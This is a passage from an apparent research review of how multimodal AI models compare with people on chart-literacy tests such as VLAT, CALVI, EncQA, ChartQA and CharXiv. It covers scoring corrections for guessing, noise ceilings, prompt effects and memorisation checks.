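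The lead on bubble charts comes from VLAT's bubble chart, the only one in the suite. Newer results show that a single chart can make a large difference. In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026), models answered VLAT both as themselves and while playing readers with low, medium or high chart literacy. As themselves, they got all the pie chart questions right, compared with 90 percent for people, and led by 0.30 on the area chart and 0.12 on the bar chart, but trailed by 0.07 on the line chart.

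*Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) used reVLAT, a reworked version of VLAT. Its best model, Qwen, scored 100 percent on area charts, maps and histograms, but only 52 percent on stacked bars and 66.7 percent on pie charts, which is what two right answers out of three would give. In *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were the best models on most chart types, but models in general struggled with stacked bars and treemaps. Pie charts were among the types where accuracy fell most from VLAT to reVLAT.

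Several generations of models have therefore had difficulty with stacked bars, while their results on pie charts vary from one chart to another. However, the two reVLAT results are accuracies, not gaps between models and people, and people may also find stacked bars hard.

Verma and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4V did well on the same categories as people. The correlation was 0.40 across graph types (p = 0.091) and 0.94 across task types (p = 0.005). The second correlation is less impressive than it looks because, judging by its p-value, it seems to come from only six points, probably the three task types in the multiple-choice tests and the same three in the numerical tests. If GPT-4V and people both found the same answer format easier, that alone would raise the correlation.

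### Graph, format and test overlap

Icon arrays appear only in GGR, the test on which GPT-4V trailed people by the most. GGR accepts only exact numbers for most of its questions. The equations described above have no separate term for the test, so a large gap on icon arrays would be likely even if GPT-4V read them as well as it read GGR's other charts. Comparing icon arrays with the bar, line and pie charts in GGR would remove this problem, but GGR has only 13 items, so the result would be very uncertain.

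Separating the multiple-choice tests from the numerical ones doesn't solve the problem either, because Verma and colleagues put all of GGR with the multiple-choice tests. The icon array's results therefore appear beside VLAT's, where a guess is often right.

In GGR, answer format also varies with task type. *Assessment of graph literacy among German medical students* reports that all four "read the data" questions ask for a number, as do three of the four "read between the data" questions. Three of the five "read beyond the data" questions are multiple choice. A model that reads charts poorly but guesses well could therefore look better at drawing conclusions from a chart than at reading a value from it.

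A chart's subject may also affect scores. In *Evaluating convergence between two data visualization literacy assessments*, Brockbank, Verma and colleagues (2025) gave GGR and VLAT to 1,113 people in the United States. They point out that existing tests have so few charts of each type that the graph type is nearly always tied to particular data. Someone may do well on VLAT's treemap because they know a lot about its subject.

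They also tried to predict which questions each person would get wrong. The average squared error was 5.07 for predictions based on graph type, 9.62 for those based on question type, and 0.93 for those based on four factors extracted from the answers themselves. The team could not say what most of these factors stood for. Predicting each item's average would give an error below 0.25 if answers were scored as 0 or 1, and about 1 if the scores were standardised. Errors of 5 and 10 therefore suggest that the predictions from graph and question type failed for technical reasons, so the comparison probably understates how much these categories matter.

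HOLF-Multi allows the cleanest comparison of graph types within CHART-6. It shows the same eight datasets as bar, line and scatter plots, and every answer is a number scored with the same 5 percent tolerance. If the gap differed between its line charts and its bar charts, the answer format, scoring and data could not be the cause. However, it covers only three graph types and leaves out the ones on which GPT-4V did unusually well or badly.

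### EncQA: the same tasks with different encodings

Mukherjee and colleagues built EncQA to separate what a question asks from how the chart shows the data. They varied the visual encoding, which is the feature of a mark that represents the data, rather than the graph type. A bar chart uses length, a scatter plot uses position, a bubble chart may use area, and a shaded map uses the darkness of each region. EncQA covers six encodings (position, length, area, lightness, hue and shape) and eight tasks. Two of the tasks are about correlation, which makes no sense for hue and shape, so there are 44 combinations.

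The team generated at least 25 charts for each combination, 2,076 charts and 2,250 questions in total. The charts are simple and don't show their values as text. They have no real-world subject, so a model can't answer from general knowledge. Mukherjee also worked on CHART-6, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The team tested nine models. These are the accuracies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the four encodings that can show quantities:

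| Task | Answer | Length | Position | Area | Lightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one value | Number | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Work out the average | Number | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| List values above or below a limit | List | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Find the largest or smallest | Multiple choice | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Find the outlier | Multiple choice | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
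| Say which of two charts has the higher average | Two options | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Say whether two variables are correlated | Two options | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Say which of two charts shows more correlation | Two options | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

No encoding is best or worst for every task. GPT-4o could always pick out the darkest or lightest circle, but it correctly read a circle's value from its darkness only 16 percent of the time. Reading a value from lightness or area requires matching the mark to a legend, and all the models did worse at this than at reading a position or length from an axis. When judging correlation, GPT-4o was almost perfect with scatter plots and no better than chance with bars. A test using only scatter plots and one using only bars would therefore give opposite impressions of whether GPT-4o can recognise a correlation.

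The ranking of models also depends on the combination of graph and task. GPT-4o scored 0.67 overall, and InternVL2-26B, an open model, scored 0.54. But when the task was to read a value from the length of a bar, InternVL2-26B got 72 percent right and GPT-4o got 38 percent.

Within a row of the table, the answer format and scoring are the same, so the differences between encodings are easier to interpret than those in CHART-6. Differences between rows are harder to interpret because the format changes with the task. Some of the difference between 0.16 and 1.00 for lightness arises because one task required a number and the other offered options.

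In the numerical rows, the chart values come from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and answers within 5 percent count as correct. Someone who knew this and answered "50" every time, without looking at the chart, would be right for about 38 percent of single values and 74 percent of averages of five values. GPT-4o did no better than that at reading bar lengths, and much worse at averages. The models didn't know the distribution, so they weren't guessing in this way. But averages vary less than single values, so a rough estimate is more often close enough. This helps explain a result that surprised the team: with area and lightness, models did about as well at averaging values as at reading just one.

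EncQA has no human scores, so it can't show how far models trail people. This matters most for area and lightness. Earlier research found that people make precise judgements best from position, so they would probably also do worse with area or lightness, and the gap there could be smaller than the gap for bars.

### What larger models improved

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether larger models do better on EncQA by comparing three sizes of InternVL2, with about 2, 8 and 26 billion parameters, and by comparing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini. On many combinations of task and encoding, accuracy rose little or not at all with size. When a larger model was better at a task, it was rarely better with every encoding.

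This evidence about size is limited because it comes from one open family of models and one pair whose sizes are not public. The two smaller InternVL2 models also use the same 300-million-parameter component to process images, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of a larger language component. The largest model's image component has 6 billion parameters, but many combinations still showed little improvement.

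Letting a model reason before answering helped with some tasks and not others. OpenAI's o1, which used between 400 and 8,590 tokens (pieces of text) per question, had an overall score of 0.73. Its large gains over GPT-4o were on tasks that combine counting with a further step, such as finding the average number of marks per colour, where GPT-4o was right 4 percent of the time and o1 78 percent. o1 was slightly worse than GPT-4o at reading a single value from length, position or area, and equally poor at reading one from lightness. A test with many counting problems would show a large improvement from GPT-4o to o1, while a test of reading values would show none.

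### Equal scores with different mistakes

One EncQA task asks which colour or shape has an unusual number of marks. Several models got about half of these items right. They were nearly always right when the outlier had unusually few marks and nearly always wrong when it had unusually many. Someone who missed half the items at random would score the same but make quite different mistakes.

A model can match people's average score on a test while failing on different items. Suppose people get 90 percent right on half of the items and 50 percent on the other half. A model that gets 50 percent on the first half and 90 percent on the second has the same average of 70 percent, so the gap is zero, even though the model does worst where people do best. Another model that gets 50 percent on the first half and 10 percent on the second trails people by 40 percentage points, but like them it does better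 on the first half.

To detect this, Verma and colleagues compared error patterns by correlating a model's share of correct answers on each item with people's share. Different groups of people can have very similar error patterns even when their scores differ. In Brockbank and colleagues' study, a sample matched to the US population got 78.6 percent of the GGR and VLAT items right and a sample of university students got 73.9 percent, but the correlation between the two groups' results on individual items was 0.96.

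### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of human chart reading would not correlate perfectly with human data, because the human figures are estimates. With ten answers per item, one group could easily get 60 percent right and the next 80 percent, and the noise ceiling accounts for this variation.

Verma and colleagues estimated it by randomly splitting the people into two halves and correlating the halves' error patterns, a method called split-half reliability. Each half has only half as many people as the full sample, so its figures are noisier. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that. If r is the correlation between the halves, the estimate for the full sample is

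2r / (1 + r).

For example, a correlation of 0.80 between halves becomes 0.89. This is how well a second group of people of the same size would agree with the first. A model that knew the true difficulty of every item could do slightly better, about 0.94, because only the people's scores would be noisy.

The table shows the highest correlation any model achieved on valid responses, and GPT-4V's correlation when invalid responses count as wrong. When scored this second way, GPT-4V came closest to people on every test. The 95 percent confidence intervals are in brackets.

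| Test | Closest model, valid responses only | GPT-4V, invalid responses counted as wrong | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGR | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.45), GPT-4V | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.42) | 1.00 |
| VLAT | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.47), LLaVA 13B | 0.38 (0.19 to 0.57) | 1.00 |
| CALVI | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.78), Pix2Struct | 0.31 (0.12 to 0.50) | 0.99 |
| HOLF | 0.42 (0.34 to 0.50), LLaVA 34B | 0.44 (0.37 to 0.50) | 0.89 |
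| HOLF-Multi | 0.63 (0.50 to 0.74), GPT-4V | 0.55 (0.43 to 0.65) | 0.99 |
| ChartQA-Human | 0.43 (0.29 to 0.56), GPT-4V | 0.34 (0.22 to 0.45) | 0.89 |

The ceilings are lowest for HOLF and ChartQA-Human, which have only about ten human answers per item. No model came close to the ceiling on any test, so noise in the human data can't explain the low correlations.

On VLAT, GPT-4V had the highest accuracy of the eight models when only valid responses counted, but a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters had an error pattern closer to people's. The confidence intervals are wide, so this ranking could easily change with other items.

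In 2024, Verma and colleagues instead measured how often two test-takers gave the same answer, because a question has one right answer but many wrong ones. On VLAT, people with more and less mathematical training matched each other 68 percent of the time, and the four models matched people 44 percent of the time. On GGR, the figures were 68 and 18 percent. These figures include matches on right answers, so they still partly measure accuracy. If a model gets 62 percent right and people get 75 percent, both will be right on about 47 percent of the items even if their mistakes are unrelated.

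*Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026) cites CHART-6 to argue that models read charts differently from people, not just less well. The correlations are consistent with that, but the noise ceiling is a demanding standard for a single model because it describes how well one group's average predicts another's. One person's answers don't follow the group average closely either. Suppose the share of people who answer an item correctly averages 0.75 across items, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If one person's chance of answering each item correctly equaled that share, their error pattern would still correlate only about 0.46 with the group's, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

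In 2024, GPT-4V nearly always gave the same answer when asked the same VLAT item again, so asking it ten times added little information. In this respect it resembles one person more than a crowd, so its correlation of 0.38 on VLAT is not clearly lower than an ordinary person's would be. Researchers could settle this for GGR and VLAT with existing data, because every person answered every item. They would correlate each person's answers with the average of everyone else's and check whether GPT-4V's correlation falls outside the range for people.

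## Two chart tests given by different teams from 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, GPT-4 got 53 percent of the questions right on VLAT, a 53-item test of ordinary charts that also formed part of CHART-6. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 94 percent right on a rebuilt version. Models clearly improved in between, but the teams also used different charts, instructions and scoring rules, and only some let a model skip a question. A few studies changed one of these things at a time, which shows roughly how much each one matters. There are fewer results on misleading charts, and any improvement there is much harder to see.

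### GPT-4 on original and altered charts

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model on Visualization Literacy*, Bendeck and Stasko (2024) gave GPT-4 the original test in January and February 2024. They told the model to answer "Omit" rather than guess, as VLAT's own instructions do. They asked every question three times and counted an answer as right only if GPT-4 gave it all three times. By this rule, it got 28 questions right and 16 wrong, and skipped 9.

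Deducting points for wrong answers, as VLAT's designers recommend, lowered GPT-4's score to 19.67. The 191 people in the original study averaged 28.82, with a standard deviation of 8.16. Bendeck and Stasko therefore placed GPT-4 at about the 16th percentile of people, although a normal distribution would put it closer to the 13th.

GPT-4 was worst at reading values. It got 3 of the 13 value questions right, but 4 of the 5 about trends. On a bar chart of internet speeds in Asia, it misread Japan's speed but correctly counted the countries with slower speeds than Thailand, a task people find harder. Eight of the nine questions it skipped were about charts with several colours.

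Skipping nine questions lowered GPT-4's percentage. Most of them had four options, so if GPT-4 had guessed, it would probably have got two or three more right and scored about 58 percent. That is close to the 62 percent that Verma and colleagues found for GPT-4V in the same year.

VLAT's charts show real data and had been public for years, so a model could answer some questions without using the charts. Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, redrew all 12 charts with random data and made sure the original answers were no longer correct. They removed the Omit option, told the models to guess if unsure, and asked for only the letter of an option. They asked each question 120 times, with the options in different orders.

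GPT-4 did better than the people in the original study on only 14 of the 53 questions, and an early version of Gemini did better on 15. Averaging the published results over all the questions gives about 38 percent for each model, barely above the 33 percent expected from random guessing.

On some questions GPT-4 did far worse than chance. One true-or-false question was whether Lenovo's share of the smartphone market was larger than Samsung's. GPT-4 got it wrong all 120 times, while guessing would have been right about 60 times. Samsung actually sold far more phones than Lenovo, so GPT-4 probably answered from memory instead of using the chart, which showed the opposite.

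Two further experiments support this explanation. When Hong and colleagues replaced the names of companies, cities and products with labels such as "City N", GPT-4's accuracy on those charts rose from 31 to 42 percent. The largest rise, from 4 to 37 percent, was on a chart of approval ratings for political parties. They also asked the questions without the charts, and for most of the 49 combinations of chart and task, neither model did significantly better with the chart than without it.

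The altered charts therefore help show whether a model reads the chart at all. They are less suitable for measuring the gap between models and people, because the human scores come from the original charts, where knowledge of the world could only help, while on the altered charts it mostly hurt the models. This may also be why the two studies disagree about what GPT-4 was good at. GPT-4 found the highest or lowest value in 8 of 12 cases on the original charts, but only about 22 percent of the time on the altered ones.

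Hong and colleagues also removed the answer options and asked for a one-word reply. About a fifth of the replies were unusable, both with and without charts, such as "fast" in answer to a question about the average internet speed. On the questions that called for words, GPT-4 was right 38 percent of the time with the chart and 28 percent without it.

### How the correction for guessing changes a lead

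Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model to match people on the original test, in a study by Pandey and Ottley (2025), *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*. They compared it with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Each model took the test ten times, with questions and options in random order, and gave a reason for every answer. In a pilot, the models never skipped a question unless explicitly told they could, so Pandey and Ottley told them this in the final prompt.

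Claude got 67.9 percent right, compared with 65.5 percent for people. In questions, that is 36.00 against 34.72, a lead of 1.28. The lead almost disappears under the correction for guessing that VLAT's designers use:

corrected score = R − W/(C − 1)

Here R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options. Skipped questions count as neither right nor wrong. Someone who guesses at random has a 1/C chance of gaining a point and a (C − 1)/C chance of losing 1/(C − 1) of a point. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 1/C, so they cancel. VLAT's questions have different numbers of options, so the penalty for a wrong answer is a third of a point with four options, half a point with three, and a full point on a true-or-false question.

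Claude skipped 4.3 questions on average and got 12.7 wrong, so it lost 7.04 points and scored 28.96. People missed 18.28 questions but lost only 5.90 points, so they scored 28.82. Claude's lead was now 0.14 points.

People missed more questions than Claude but lost fewer points to the deduction for wrong answers, so they must have left some questions blank. If they had answered every question they missed, they would have lost at least 6.09 points, which is the total if all those questions had four options, where the deduction is smallest. Claude answered more of the questions it didn't know. Its corrected score is statistically tied with the human average, which alone has a standard error of about 0.6.

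The correction widened the gap for the other three models. GPT-4o trailed people by 8.3 questions before the correction and 13.4 points after. Skipping a question helps only if the model would have got it wrong. Gemini skipped the most questions, 11.9 per run, but still had the lowest corrected score, 9.87. Each wrong answer lowered its score by 0.68 of a point on average, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o, so a larger share of Gemini's wrong answers must have been on true-or-false questions.

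### The same models on misleading charts

Pandey and Ottley also gave the four models the 45 misleading items from CALVI, on which people average 39 percent. Claude, the best of the four on VLAT, scored lowest, at 21.8 percent. Llama scored 24.4 percent, GPT-4o 28.2 and Gemini 30.0.

Pandey and Ottley conclude that models can read basic charts reasonably well but struggle with misleading ones. All four models scored lower on CALVI than on VLAT, but so did people, and the gaps between models and people suggest a different conclusion. In the table, the corrected gap is the difference in corrected scores divided by 53.

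| Model | VLAT gap | VLAT gap, corrected for guessing | CALVI gap, misleading items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4o | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.23 | −0.36 | −0.09 |

Only Claude was further behind people on CALVI's misleading charts than on VLAT. The other three models were closer to people on CALVI, probably because, as with Pix2Struct in CHART-6, the misleading charts fool most people too.

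Claude's last place also depends on very few questions. The difference between 21.8 and 30.0 percent is less than four of the 45 items, whereas Claude's lead over GPT-4o on VLAT was almost ten questions. There is fairly good evidence that Claude did worse relative to people on misleading charts, but only weak evidence that it did worse than the other models. If the ranking is real, one explanation is that a model that reads a misleading chart accurately and answers according to what it appears to show will regularly choose the wrong answer, while a model that guesses will sometimes avoid it.

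The averages hide large differences between types of misleading chart. Models beat people on these:

- **Missing normalization**, where a chart shows totals although the question needs a rate, such as cases per person. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini were right every time, while people and Llama were right 10 percent of the time.
- **Concealed uncertainty**, where a chart leaves out how uncertain its figures are. Claude scored 100 percent and Gemini 90, compared with about 50 for people.
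- **Cherry picking**, where a chart shows only part of the relevant data. GPT-4o scored 80 percent, which was more than people did.

All four models scored zero when data were missing from the chart. When so many marks overlapped that they hid one another (overplotting), Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini scored zero and Llama scored 10 percent. When an axis ran in an unusual direction, such as upside down, the models were right 8 to 18 percent of the time and people about half the time.

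Some of these categories may contain very few questions. Every score on missing normalization is either 10 or 100 percent, which could come from one question asked ten times. A model could also do well on missing normalization and concealed uncertainty by habitually answering that the chart doesn't support a conclusion. That habit would lower its score on CALVI's 15 ordinary charts, but Pandey and Ottley gave the models only the misleading ones.

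Each person answered only a third of the misleading items, while the models answered all of them. This makes the human average less precise but doesn't bias it. How the charts were shown may matter more. People saw the misleading charts mixed with ordinary ones in one sitting, so an obviously wrong chart could have made them more wary of the next, whereas the models saw each question separately.

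### Telling a model how to read the chart

Das, Tarun and Mueller suspected that models did badly on VLAT partly because the prompts didn't tell them how to approach the questions. In *Charts-of-Thought* (2025), they compared a plain prompt, similar to Bendeck and Stasko's, with one that told the model to copy all the chart's values into a table, sort them, check them against the chart, and answer from the table alone.

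One question about an altered chart was how many months had cheaper coffee than December 2014. The options were 3, 5, 9 and 12, and the right answer was 12. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 answered 5, and Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 9. With the four steps, Gemini and Claude got it right, while GPT-4.5 answered 11, which wasn't one of the options.

The table shows the results on altered charts, with scores corrected for guessing in brackets.

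| Model | Right answers out of 53, plain prompt | Right answers out of 53, four steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 34.67 (23.50) | 42.00 (35.67) |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 42.67 (37.72) | 46.67 (42.78) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.33 (39.89) | 50.33 (49.44) |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 got almost exactly as many questions right as people had on the original charts. After the correction it was 5.3 points behind them, but with the four-step prompt it was 6.9 points ahead. So whether GPT-4.5 trailed, matched or beat people depended on the prompt and the scoring rule.

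Das and colleagues also tried the four-step prompt on an older GPT-4 model, using the original charts. They list 29.33 right answers for GPT-4 in Bendeck and Stasko's study. With the four-step prompt, the older model got 34.67 right and GPT-4.5 got 42.00, so the prompt added about five right answers and the newer model about seven more.

This division is uncertain, because Das and colleagues call the older model "GPT-4.o", while Bendeck and Stasko used a GPT-4 version from November 2023. If the rerun used GPT-4o, which came out later, some of the five questions are also due to the change of model.

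Das and colleagues also checked whether models had memorised the test. GPT-4.5's answers to nine of the original questions matched the published answers word for word, which may be a sign of memorisation. But its corrected score was slightly lower on the original charts (34.33) than on the altered ones (35.67), so memory didn't give it an overall advantage. Claude's two scores were also nearly equal.

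With the same four-step prompt, Gemini scored 42.78 on the altered charts and 33.50 on the originals. Das and colleagues had meant the two versions to be equally difficult, but changing the version affected Gemini's score more than changing the prompt did.

People had no four-step instructions. When VLAT's designers tried out the test, they gave people 25 seconds per question, which isn't enough to copy a chart into a table, sort it and check it. People with a pencil and no time limit might score considerably higher than the human baseline of 28.82.

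### From 38 to 94 percent

Two studies from 2026 also used altered charts, and their results for OpenAI's models are far apart. In January, *Do MLLMs See What We See?* reported 86.4 percent for Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 74.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 73.2 for Gemini 2.5 and 49.1 for GPT-5. In June, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues reported 91.1 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*.

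OpenAI's models are unlikely to have had such trouble with charts with GPT-5 and then almost none by GPT-5.2. In the January study, a model had to give its choice along with a reason of up to five sentences and the coordinates of the places it had looked at, all in a fixed data format. It could also choose "I'm not sure", which counted as an error. Any of these conditions could have lowered GPT-5's score.

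In a pilot with 20 questions, Claude's accuracy ranged from 67 to 79 percent depending on the order of the answer options.

The models in the January study had to explain their answers, which also showed how they went wrong. Asked how many Asian countries had slower internet than South Korea, Claude estimated South Korea's speed at 14.5 megabits per second. It then counted China and Vietnam as slower, although it had read both as 16.8. It answered 11 instead of 8. The mistake was partly in the comparison, so reading the chart more accurately would not have been enough to fix it. On pie charts and stacked bars, however, most of Claude's errors came from misreading values.

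Seto and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of progress because they followed the procedure of the earlier study by Hong and colleagues. They used the same prompt, asked every question 120 times and again varied the order of the options. Only the models and the data in the charts were new. GPT-4 and the early Gemini had averaged about 38 percent, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored 91.1 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 93.7 and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9. The gains of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash are far larger than any effect of prompts or option order in these studies, so most of the improvement must come from better models.

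Better prompts no longer helped much. Seto and colleagues showed the models one worked example before each question, taken from an earlier version of the test, with either just the answer or the steps leading to it. Both kinds of example raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by about two and a half points. Gemini's score rose 1.5 points with the answer alone and fell 1.8 with the steps. Prompts may matter less now because newer models often reason through a problem before answering, whether or not the prompt tells them to.

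Claude's results were very different. Its score fell from 79.9 percent to 57.3 percent with one worked example, and to 56.8 percent with an example that included the steps. Its accuracy at reading a value from the line chart, one of the easiest tasks in the test, fell from 100 percent to zero.

The most likely cause is the scoring. The prompt asked for only a letter, but Claude tended to discuss each option in turn. Seto and colleagues used a script to find the answer in each reply, and they acknowledge that it could mark a correct reply wrong because the reply mentioned all the letters. Both 79.9 and 57.3 may therefore be too low. The team kept the prompt so that the results would be comparable with the earlier ones. Reading a sample of Claude's replies would show how much of the drop was real.

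### The people never saw the new charts

Seto and colleagues write that the three models have reached "greater than human-levels of visualization literacy". Claude beat people or got a perfect score on 40 of the 53 questions, and the other two models did so on 47. But the human scores still come from the original charts. The table shows how conditions varied between the studies.

| Study | Charts | Could the model skip? | Required reply | Highest share right |
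|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendeck and Stasko | Original | Yes | The same option three times | GPT-4, 53% |
| Hong and colleagues | Altered | No | A letter | GPT-4 and Gemini, about 38% |
| Pandey and Ottley | Original | Yes | An option and a reason | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 68% |
| Das and colleagues | Altered | Not mentioned in the prompt | An option, or four steps and then an option | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 84% or 95% |
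| *Do MLLMs See What We See?* | Altered | "I'm not sure" | An option, a reason and coordinates | Qwen3-VL, 86% |
| Seto and colleagues | Altered again | No | A letter | Gemini 3 Flash, 94% |

Changing the data in a chart can make a question much easier or harder. The taller of two bars is easy to pick out if it is twice the height of the other, but hard if they are nearly the same height. The wrong options also affect difficulty, because a rough reading is enough to choose between 10, 20, 30 and 40, but not between 19, 20, 21 and 22. Gemini 2.0 Pro's nine-point difference between two versions shows that such changes can affect models' scores, and they could easily affect people's too.

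A few of the remaining failures are hard to interpret for this reason. On the new scatterplot, Claude never read the value correctly, Gemini did so 7 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 Pro 33 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, and people scored 85 percent on the original chart. On the new stacked area chart, Claude and GPT-5.2 Pro never found the year when one series peaked, and Gemini found it 35 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people on the original. The models may be bad at these tasks, or the new charts may be hard to read. Testing a few dozen people on the new charts could show which, and would take an afternoon.

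People would also have scored higher under the models' conditions. They could leave questions blank, and the percentages count blanks as wrong. Seto and colleagues told the models to guess, which earns some points by luck. This advantage is too small to explain a lead of 26 or 28 percentage points, but it could reverse the result on individual questions where people and models had close scores.

Gemini scored above the human average on the scientific visualization test by Do, Ta and Wang, and the human scores came from the same set of charts. That makes it more believable that the best models now do better than the average person on some chart tests, although this test measures a different kind of chart reading from VLAT.

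### Naming what is wrong with a chart

The newest models did much worse when Seto and colleagues asked them what was misleading about a chart. The charts came from Misleading ChartQA, a benchmark of about 3,000 charts, each with one deliberate fault. Seto and colleagues gave the models a list of possible faults with definitions and asked them to name all that applied. They left out charts with missing data or concealed uncertainty, because those looked misleading only alongside the benchmark's original questions. They also made versions of 285 charts with the fault removed.

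The score for each chart was the number of faults in both the model's list and the answer key, divided by the number in either. Since the key had one fault per chart, a model that named it along with three others scored 0.25.

None of the models did well on every kind of fault. They were particularly poor at noticing when a line chart showed only a convenient part of the data or a chart grouped its data misleadingly. They also reported faults that weren't in the answer key. On the corrected charts, which should have had none, Claude Opus 4.5 named 0.9 faults per chart on average, GPT-5.2 Pro 1.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 2.2. The most common false alarm was that the chart was too small. Some of these complaints may have been fair, since removing the one deliberate fault doesn't guarantee a perfect chart, and what counts as too small is a matter of opinion.

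Claude was the best of the three at this task, although it had the lowest score on the VLAT variant. This looks like the reverse of what happened to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led on VLAT and came last on CALVI, but differences in scoring may have caused part of Claude's change in rank. For the misleading charts, the models had to put their answers in a fixed data format, so Claude's long explanations could no longer make the script misread its answers, as they could on the VLAT variant.

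There is no human baseline for naming the faults in these charts, so we can't tell whether the models trail people at it. Most people would probably find it difficult too, since people average 39 percent on CALVI's misleading items.

Recognizing a misleading chart feature is also a different ability from not being fooled by it, as Bendeck and Stasko found in 2024 when they showed GPT-4 six pairs of honest and deceptive charts. In one pair, two bars differed slightly, and the deceptive version cut off the bottom of the axis to exaggerate the difference. GPT-4 rated the difference 1 out of 5 on the honest chart and 5 out of 5 on the deceptive one, yet it pointed out the cut axis when asked whether the deceptive chart used any misleading tactics. By contrast, GPT-4 gave the same rating to a line chart and a version stretched to look steeper, but never mentioned the stretching. When the vertical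 axis was upside down, it read a rising trend as a falling one and didn't notice the reversed axis even with the two charts side by side.

So neither the poor results on Misleading ChartQA nor the 2026 models' high scores on ordinary charts show whether those models would draw wrong conclusions from misleading charts. CALVI tests this more directly and already has human scores for the same items. Giving it to the newer models, with the ordinary charts included, would show whether they have improved on misleading charts as much as they have on VLAT.

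## Chart tests built for AI models

VLAT, GGR and CALVI have human scores because their designers wanted to measure people. When AI companies release a new model, they usually quote other chart tests, which researchers built to rank models. Ranking models doesn't require testing people, and some teams didn't test any.

Masry, Do and colleagues published *ChartQA* in 2022, and CHART-6 took its ChartQA-Human questions from it. Wang, Xia and colleagues published *CharXiv* in 2024, and Tang, Kim and colleagues published *ChartMuseum* in 2025. Surge AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, released *Chartography* in 2026.

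| Test | Source of charts | Question writers | Answers and grading | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Four websites | Online workers and a language model | Short answers; numbers within 5 percent, words exact | None |
| CharXiv | Scientific papers | Graduate students, with samples from GPT-4V | Short answers, graded by GPT-4o | In-house participants |
| ChartMuseum | 184 websites | 13 computer scientists | Short answers, graded by GPT-4.1 mini | Six of the question writers |
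| Chartography | Professional work | Professionals who use such charts | Short answers; accepted range set for each question | None |

The three later teams deliberately chose kinds of question that are hard for models, but none of the four teams describes keeping individual questions because models had failed them. The next table shows the gaps at publication and more recently.

| Test | Best model at publication | People | First gap | Recent score | Recent gap |
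|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 52% | – | Unknown | 85–90% | Unknown |
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 47.1% | 80.5% | −0.33 | 86.1% (93.2% with tools) | +0.06 (+0.13 with tools) |
| ChartMuseum | 63.0% | 93.0% | −0.30 | Over 80% | Above −0.13 |
| Chartography | 45% | – | Unknown | 73.4% | Unknown |

### ChartQA and the missing human score

ChartQA's bar, line and pie charts come from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Masry and colleagues asked online workers to write questions that needed at least two steps of arithmetic or logic, or that referred to visual features such as a bar's colour. A language model wrote more questions from written summaries of charts. The test set has 1,250 human-written questions and 1,250 machine-made ones. The best model got 40 percent of the human-written questions right and 64 percent of the machine-made ones.

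The team accepted numbers within 5 percent of the true value because its models first converted each chart into a table, which introduced small errors.

To check ChartQA's answer key, a second worker answered every human-written question. The two workers' answers matched exactly 61 percent of the time. In a sample of 500, they matched 79 percent of the time once the team ignored typos and differences such as "3$" and "3 dollars". The 79 percent measures agreement between workers, and when they disagreed, the mistake may have been the question writer's. Masry and colleagues settled those cases by hand. The figure is therefore not a human score that can be compared with the 85 to 90 percent that Tang and colleagues found for most current models. How far the models of 2022 trailed people on ChartQA is unknown.

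A high score on ChartQA is also weak evidence that a model can judge the shapes in a chart. Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet copy out the text printed on each chart before it knew the question, then answer from that text alone. On ChartQA, it got 74.1 percent right this way, compared with 87.4 percent when it had the picture. On ChartMuseum, it got 15.2 percent right without the picture and 61.3 percent with it.

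### CharXiv, where a model passed the human score

Wang and colleagues suspected that open models did well on ChartQA and similar tests because they had trained on material much like the tests. They took 174 questions from three older tests and made two new versions, one with different questions about the same charts and one with different charts. The proprietary models' scores changed little, but most open models did much worse. SPHINX V2's score fell from 63.2 to 28.7 percent when only the questions changed.

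CharXiv uses 2,323 varied charts from papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post their research. Each chart has four descriptive questions made from templates, such as how the subplots are arranged, and one reasoning question. For the reasoning questions, graduate students saw ten sample questions written by GPT-4V and could choose one, change one or write their own.

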